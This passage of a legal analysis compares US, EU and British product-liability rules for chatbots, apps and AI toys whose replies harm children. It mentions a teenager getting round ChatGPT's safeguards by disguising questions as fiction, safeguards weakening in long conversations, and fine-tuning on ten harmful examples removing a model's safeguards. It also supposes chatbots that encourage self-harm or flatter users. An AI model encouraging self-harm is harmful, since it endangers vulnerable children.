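The Raine entry comes from MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports the murder-suicide ruling, and Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reports the return of Florida's suit to state court. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* covers Florida's request about minors.

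The closest guide to how a jury might react is a social media case. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction and the harm that followed, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. Her lawyers attacked the platforms' design rather than the posts on them. That is harder with a chatbot, because its design and its words come from the same company and are difficult to separate.

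### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

A child who hurts herself after talking to a chatbot has usually had other troubles, and defendants will point to them. The girl had fallen out with her friends that day, and Sewell's therapist blamed social media. In California the family must show that the company's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, but it need not be the only cause.

Families who sue can expect defences like OpenAI's in Raine. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by getting round its safeguards.

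Misuse is a defence only if the company could not have foreseen it. Teenagers often sign up without asking their parents, and OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. It is less clear whether the company could have foreseen a 16-year-old disguising his questions as fiction, though doing so is not unusual.

A child's prior illness is a more serious problem for families. In principle a defendant must take its victims as it finds them, so a company is not excused because a healthier child would not have been harmed by the same reply. But the company can argue that the illness alone would have caused the same harm. Some courts also treat suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link to earlier events. That argument should carry less weight when the person is ten.

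The October suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib avoids much of this dispute. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, OpenAI has no obvious rival explanation, though it could still argue that the lack of another known cause does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

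Statistics could help, but no one has them. As an invented example, suppose that 6 in every 100 children in the girl's state of mind hurt themselves after a sympathetic reply and a helpline number, but 15 in every 100 did so after a reply that encouraged them. Of the 15, 6 would have hurt themselves anyway, so the bad reply made the difference for 9, or 60%. That is enough, because a family must normally prove that its account is more likely than not. If the second figure were 10 in 100, the share would be only 40%, which is not enough. No ethical researcher would encourage unhappy children to hurt themselves to get the real figures, so lawyers will probably have to rely on clinicians who read the transcripts.

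The transcripts are unusually good evidence because they record what the child wrote, what the chatbot answered and when, whereas a family suing over social media may struggle to reconstruct what a teenager saw. *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury* (2025), a post by the plaintiffs' law firm Panish, reports that the judge in the social media litigation left causation to the jury after hearing evidence that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could cause the harm. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation in other ways.

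The type of injury matters too. A federal court in New York dismissed claims over gambling addiction because it read the state's product liability law as requiring physical injury, according to Mondaq. The girl's injury is physical, but a teenager who stopped sleeping and seeing friends because of a companion app might have no product claim under that reading.

### When the developer answers for another company's app

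California's rule on components is much like the Florida rule in Garcia. Suppose the girl used a companion app that accessed its model through an API. Her family's simplest claim is against the app maker, which offered her the finished product. To hold the model's developer liable as well, the family must show that the model was defective when the developer supplied it, or that the developer substantially participated in building it into the app.

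If the model encourages unhappy children to harm themselves even without any instructions from an app maker, the family has a good argument that the model is a defective component. The developer would reply that a general-purpose model is like steel or flour, which go into thousands of products, and that the app maker must decide whether it suits children. That reply would defeat a complaint that the model was not designed for toys, but it is weaker against a complaint that the model encourages self-harm, which is dangerous in almost any product.

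If the model behaves well on its own but the app maker told it to always take the user's side, the defect comes from the integration. Selling standard access and publishing a manual probably isn't participation. Conway cited a case in which even designing car seats together with the carmaker Saturn didn't count as participation. A developer whose engineers wrote the app's instructions, or trained a special version of the model for it, would be much more exposed to liability. This gives developers a reason to avoid working closely with app makers, including those that want help making a product safe for children.

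An API also differs from steel because the developer goes on operating the component. The developer's computers generate the replies, and the developer can filter messages or cut off a customer. This supports a negligence claim, since Conway found a duty where the defendants could control the risk. It may weaken a strict liability claim, because a developer can plausibly argue that an API is a service rather than a product.

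These difficulties don't arise with a developer's own chatbot, because the same company made both the component and the product. An AI toy bear is plainly a product, and strict liability in California extends to the shops and importers that sell it. California appeals courts have applied the rule to Amazon for goods that other companies sold on its site, so the family may have a solvent company to sue even if a foreign toy maker has disappeared. If an open-weight model has been modified, the original developer can argue that the version that harmed the girl was no longer the one it released.

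### Dividing a $10 million award

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when one company cannot pay. Character Technologies is now in Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to reorganise or sell its business under court supervision. Forty attorneys general have asked for protections for children in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company, and people with injury claims often recover only a fraction of what they are owed.

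Suppose a California jury awards the girl $2 million for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost future earnings, and $8 million for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to an app maker that has no money or insurance.

California's voters changed the rule for such cases in 1986 by passing Proposition 51. Each negligent company can still be made to pay all of the economic loss, but only its own share of the rest. The developer therefore owes:

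$2 million + 30% × $8 million = $4.4 million

The other $5.6 million was the app maker's share of the pain and suffering, and the girl never receives it.

In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corporation* (1997), a case about an injured cyclist, a California appeals court held that Proposition 51 does not apply when strictly liable defendants belong to the same chain of distribution of one defective product. Under that rule, the developer may owe the whole $10 million. It would first argue that it sold a service, that its model was not defective, or that the model and the app were separate products. Winning any of these arguments could save it $5.6 million or more.

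Florida, where Garcia sued, generally makes each company pay only its own share of everything, even in product cases.

| Rule | Developer pays | Girl never receives | Developer can claim from the app maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $3 million | $7 million | Nothing |
| California, negligence | $4.4 million | $5.6 million | $1.4 million |
| California, strict liability in one chain | $10 million | Nothing | $7 million |

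The last column shows what the developer paid beyond its 30% share of the award. A company can normally recover that excess from the one that should have paid it, but here the app maker has nothing left. So the rules decide whether the injured child or the company that supplied the model bears the loss when an app maker fails. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that a defendant who harms someone intentionally cannot use Proposition 51 to reduce what it owes, which gives families a further reason to allege, as Shamblin's parents do, that OpenAI deliberately encouraged a suicide.

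### What contracts can and cannot change

Companies can agree in advance who will bear such a loss through an *indemnity clause*, in which one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. If a developer's API terms made the app maker indemnify it for claims about the app, the developer in the strict liability example could demand the full $10 million back, not only $7 million. A company like Snap could pay that, but an insolvent start-up could not, so the developer would have to rely on any insurance it had required the start-up to buy.

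App makers would like a similar promise from model developers, but few have the bargaining power to get one. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a clause, a toy maker that spent $20,000 on API access in the previous year and lost a $10 million case could recover only $20,000, even if the model caused all the harm.

The contract between the two companies does not bind the girl, because she did not sign it. She can sue either company and leave them to settle afterwards who reimburses whom. The terms she accepted when she opened her account are also a weak defence, because children can usually cancel contracts they make, and American courts generally do not let the seller of a new product use its terms to escape liability for injuring someone. A parent who sets up a toy and accepts its terms may have agreed to take disputes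 to private arbitration instead of court. States differ on whether that agreement also covers the child's own claim.

### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would settle some of these disputes. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design and failure to warn. The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, emphasises that the bill would cover people of any age, while many other bills cover only minors.

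Under the bill, the girl's family would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product. Maryland's SB 827 would do the same for some claims in that state. The federal bill would not settle whether a chatbot's replies are speech, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment. The family would still have to prove causation.

The bill would put liability on the developer first. An app maker would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. That would help a family whose app maker is bankrupt, but it would also create new disputes. A developer would argue that an app maker substantially modified the system by giving it hidden instructions to play a jealous boyfriend, while the app maker would argue that it used the API as the developer intended. The bill would also limit developers' power to contract out of liability, which would protect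 small app makers more than children, who can already sue. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

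## Who pays under European and British liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whereas American families first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is one. Under the directive, people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Great Britain still relies on an Act of 1987 that covers physical goods, so German and British families may get different outcomes in claims about the same app.

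### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It covers software whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and one of its recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. A developer therefore gains much less than in the United States by arguing that its API is a service.

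Compensation covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. The ten-year-old girl's physical injury clearly qualifies. A teenager who became depressed after months of using a companion app could also claim if a doctor had diagnosed the depression, but loneliness alone would not qualify. National law still determines how much a victim receives for pain and suffering.

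According to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, the directive does not apply to older products. Under EU law, the date that matters is when a company first supplied the individual item, so a talking bear shipped to European shops in November 2026 comes under the old rules, and an identical bear shipped the following January comes under the new ones. The old rules will therefore govern most of the toys that children receive at Christmas 2026. A software update that substantially modifies a product counts as placing it on the market again. A chatbot launched in 2023 would probably come under the directive once its developer replaced the underlying model.

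Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its 1989 act. If a country is late, a family there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a company, because directives bind governments. The country's courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allowed, and the family might have a claim against the state for the delay. National laws should be much alike, since states may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive except where it allows.

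### Whether a harmful reply is a defect

EU product liability law now treats software as a product, but not information. The recital that lists AI systems as software also says that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books. A company could argue that its chatbot worked as designed and that the girl's complaint is about the content of its replies.

The leading case for that argument concerns a health column in the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung. On 31 December 2016 the column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, as Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Consumer protection* explains. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. In June 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court,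 ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product.

The court reasoned that the 1985 directive covered movable goods, not services, and that the advice was a service. The advice concerned the use of horseradish and was unrelated to the printed newspaper, which was only its medium. A product can be judged defective only by its inherent characteristics, and the advice was not one of the newspaper's. *Product Liability for Information products*, a commentary in the European Review of Private Law, supports the court's conclusion but not all of its arguments.

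The Krone ruling fits chatbots badly, partly because the newspaper could have corrected its horseradish column without changing how it makes newspapers. A developer whose model encourages unhappy children to hurt themselves has to change the software, by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or adding a filter. The model's tendency is a characteristic of the product in a way that the column's mistake was not.

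The second reason is that the new directive counts a digital service as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions. Traffic data supplied to a navigation system is the directive's own example. Traffic data is information, so the lawmakers must have thought that wrong information could make a product defective. They also wrote in a recital that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

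Companies can still rely on Krone in some cases. If a chatbot quotes a web page word for word and the page gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, the chatbot resembles the newspaper. A wrong fact that the model produced itself is less like Krone. The girl's case is even less like it, because the chatbot made her distress worse by the way it responded, without misinforming her. No court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot, and a national court will probably have to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice.

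Even if a chatbot's reply can reveal a defect, one bad reply may not prove one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and it is hard to say how often a chatbot may fail before it falls below that standard. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that products with AI in them are difficult to assess in the usual way because they show "behavior" rather than the static conditions of ordinary goods. The law judges people's behaviour by asking what a reasonable person would have done, but it has no such standard for a product's behaviour.

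The directive requires courts to consider how people will foreseeably use the product, how its ability to keep learning affects its safety, and the specific needs of the group it is meant for. Foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children. The makers of a talking bear therefore face a strict standard, and the maker of a general assistant cannot assume that every user is a sensible adult. A warning that a chatbot may make mistakes does not by itself make a defective chatbot safe.

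Hong Wu of Oxford University argues more broadly that EU law, including the new directive, rests on rights and products and is ill-suited to the harms of companion AI (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI*, 2026). That seems right for a dependence that grows over months, where a family may be unable to point to any one thing the product did wrong. It is less convincing for the girl, whose family can point to a message and an injury on the same night.

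### Proving the defect and the cause

The family must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive eases this in several ways:

- If the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a chatbot this could include the app's instructions, filter logs and safety tests.
- If the company does not disclose that evidence, the court presumes a defect.
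- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

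The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The second presumption of defect links compensation to product safety law. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to toys in August 2028, a court might presume that a toy is defective if its maker ignored the risk to under-18s.

The rule on typical damage helps the girl most. Self-injury is the typical result of a defect that encourages self-injury, so the company would have to show that she would have hurt herself anyway. The last rule helps more in some countries than in others, because the directive leaves the ordinary standard of proof to national law. A German judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so it is easier for a claimant to have to show only that it is likely. In Ireland, claimants in civil cases ordinarily already have to show only that something is more likely than not.

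### Which companies share the bill

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of the finished product is liable. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's maker integrated or connected the component and it made the product defective. When a toy maker connects its bear to a developer's model through an API, the model is a component, so the family can sue both companies. The developer has a defence if the defect comes from the toy's design or from instructions the toy maker gave the developer. This defence resembles the American rule on component makers, and it would matter if the toy maker had told the model to always agree with the child.

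Both companies remain responsible after the sale for whatever they still control. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, if this was within the manufacturer's control. A toy maker that lets its supplier replace the AI model in a toy bear has consented to the change, so it cannot defend itself by showing that the bear was safe when it left the factory.

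When several companies are liable, they are jointly liable, so the victim can collect the full award from any of them, much as under California's strict liability rule for a single chain of distribution. If the toy maker is insolvent, the developer of a defective model pays the whole award. The developer owes nothing if the model was not defective, and the girl then has to seek compensation from someone else.

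The directive lets the girl claim against several companies. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the goods is liable. A shop is liable if it fails to name one of these companies within a month of being asked, and so are some online marketplaces. None of them can use a contract to limit what it owes the girl, but companies can agree among themselves who bears the loss. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that a small software maker may have a contract that stops the finished product's manufacturer from reclaiming money from it. That could protect a start-up that supplies a filter to a large toy company, but a developer the size of OpenAI is too big to qualify.

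### Britain's law for goods

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old EU directive, also imposes strict liability for "goods" and electricity. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the Act applies to AI systems that are part of a tangible product, but not to pure software such as chatbots built on language models. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Law Commission, which independently reviews the law of England and Wales, has also doubted that the Act applies to software.

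The family of a girl hurt by a talking toy bear can claim under the Act, but if the same model had hurt her through an app, they probably could not. The bear's model usually runs on a remote server. The toy maker should still be liable, because liability depends on whether the bear was safe, and a bear that tells a child to hurt herself is not. The model's developer may well not be liable, because the model is neither goods nor physically part of the bear.

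Timing is another weakness in the law. English courts judge a product's safety at the time it was supplied and without hindsight, according to Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU*. Parliament did not have in mind products whose behaviour could change after sale. If a toy maker sold a talking bear at Christmas, the developer replaced its model in March, and the bear gave a harmful reply in April, the toy maker could say that the bear was safe when it was sold.

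English case law gives some support to families' claims over failures that happen only occasionally. In A v National Blood Authority (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that a small percentage of donated blood carried the virus but could not yet screen for it. The High Court held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. A family could argue that the public is also entitled to expect a toy never to encourage self-harm, however rare the failure. Later judges have been more willing to consider whether the producer could have avoided the risk, and a toy maker would rely on their decisions. Krone does not bind English courts because it was decided after the Brexit transition, but judges may take account of it.

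The Act also covers cross-border sales poorly. Liability falls on the producer, the importer and any company that puts its own brand on the goods. If a parent buys a toy bear through an online marketplace from a seller in China, there may be no company in Britain that the family can sue under the Act.

Northern Ireland is an exception because it will bring in the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. A family in Belfast could then sue over a chatbot in cases where a family in Liverpool could not.

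### What the Law Commission proposes

On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission published *Product liability*, which proposes a definition of "product" that would include software and AI systems, whether supplied inside an object or digitally, and the design features of social media and other online platforms. Under the proposals, online marketplaces, companies that store and ship goods, and the UK representatives of foreign manufacturers could also be liable.

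Courts could presume a defect where the evidence presents exceptional difficulties, and the Law Commission suggests a way of sharing the risk there. It also proposes a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm, which could matter more for companion apps than for any other product. The 1987 Act already covers impairment of a person's mental condition, but the leading English cases on psychiatric injury concern people who were in, or saw, a sudden accident, so they are a poor fit for a teenager who became ill over six months of conversations with such an app.

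The proposals are less clear about a developer that supplies its model to other companies, because they refer to AI systems and a general-purpose model is arguably only part of one. If the model counts as software, the developer would be strictly liable for it as a component producer if it was defective. The Law Commission intends to keep the existing defences, updated for digital products, including one that protects a component maker when the fault lies wholly in the finished product's design or in instructions from that product's maker. It would also clarify liability for products that someone has substantially modified after supply, which should help to settle who is liable for an altered open-weight model.

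The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper on AI said that complicated supply chains may make it "difficult to determine who should putatively be responsible" (PPC Land, *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late that year. The government would then have to accept the recommendations and find time for a bill, so British families will have to rely on the older law for several years if an app causes harm.

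### Negligence and the model's developer

That older law, negligence, does not depend on whether a chatbot is a product. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harm. It concluded that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

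Under the statement, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for the harm it causes. A foundation model developer is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses" of its model, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. If a company built a companion app without testing it on conversations about self-harm, that company would probably be liable for resulting harm, rather than the company that trained the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law to allocate liability in nearly the opposite way.

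Much depends on the word "unforeseeable". Ofcom's survey figures imply that about 7% of British children who use the internet had recently used a chatbot for company or as someone to talk to. Even if the true figure is half that, a developer can hardly say it did not expect lonely children to confide in its model.

English courts are not very receptive to the argument that those figures mostly describe famous chatbots and that a developer had no reason to expect children in one particular app. In Jolley v Sutton (2000), a council had left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it. It fell on one of them and paralysed him. The House of Lords held the council liable, although nobody had predicted that the boys would use a jack, because it was foreseeable that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt. Similarly, a developer need not foresee the bear or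 the homework app, only that some products built on its model will reach unhappy children.

When a developer forbids the use of its model in products for children, as Google does, the ban is evidence that the developer took some care, but also that it foresaw the risk. If campaigners then publish a list of toys whose makers say they use the model, the developer would find it hard to defend doing nothing.

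Foreseeability alone does not create a duty, however. The court would also ask how close the relationship was between the developer and the child, and whether a duty would be fair. English judges are reluctant to make one company pay for another's carelessness, and a developer has no dealings with the girl. But its computers generated the reply she read, which makes it more than a bystander. A court could more easily find that a developer owed her a duty if it operated its model through an API than if it published the model's files and never saw her messages. The taskforce similarly thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

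Responding to the draft, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warned of a "justice gap". If a system keeps learning after its release, its developer might argue that the system's later behaviour broke the chain of causation, so that nobody was liable. This concern is weaker for current chatbots, because most do not retrain themselves on each conversation and change only when the developer changes them. It applies better to an open-weight model that someone else has modified, because that person's training comes between the developer and the child.

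Families also face the more ordinary problem of proving that the reply caused the injury. Under English law, self-harm does not automatically break the chain of causation. In Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a worker who had become depressed after a factory accident nearly six years earlier. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version of the taskforce's statement also expands on "material contribution". Under that doctrine, a claimant can sometimes succeed by proving that the defendant's carelessness contributed to an injury with several causes. The girl's injury had several causes, including the quarrel with her friends.

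### Both systems on the four routes

| Route | EU, under the new directive | Great Britain now | Great Britain under the Law Commission's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot | Developer strictly liable | Developer, if negligent | Developer strictly liable |
| App using an API | App maker strictly liable, and developer if the model is defective | App maker, and less probably developer, if negligent | App maker strictly liable, and probably developer if the model is defective |
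| AI toy | Toy maker or importer strictly liable, and developer if the model is defective | Toy maker or importer strictly liable; developer only if negligent | As in the EU, with marketplaces added |
| Modified open-weight model | App maker strictly liable, and perhaps whoever modified the model | App maker, if negligent | App maker strictly liable; rules for modifiers to be clarified |

The EU entries are based on the assumption that a harmful reply can make software defective. If the Court of Justice extended Krone to chatbots, European families would again have to prove negligence in claims over apps, and perhaps over toys too.

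When a developer runs its own chatbot, the directive's main effect is on proof. The developer holds the model, the instructions and the logs, so it cannot blame a supplier or say that someone else has the evidence. A British family would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done. If the developer had nothing like OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers, that version would be useful evidence.

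EU and British law differ most when an app is built on a developer's model through an API. If the app maker has gone bankrupt, the family of a girl harmed by the app can sue the developer in the EU without proving negligence, though it must still show that the model itself was defective. In Britain, the family would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, and the taskforce expects most claimants to fail on that point.

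Claims involving open-weight models are the hardest in both Europe and Britain. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who trains a model to stop avoiding the subject of self-harm and gives it away is safe from a claim under the directive. A company that builds a commercial app on the hobbyist's version can still face a claim, because it is responsible for the free component as if it had made it. A company that publishes a model free of charge might also claim the exemption, but the family could reply that publishing it serves the company's business. Meta's Llama 4 may not count as free and open-source, because its licence restricts how people may use it.

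A company that modifies a model commercially is at greater risk of liability. Whoever substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Broadly, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and increases the risk. Unlike the test in the AI Act's guidelines, this one does not depend on how much computation the modification took. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, so even a change that small could plausibly make a company liable for the girl's injury.
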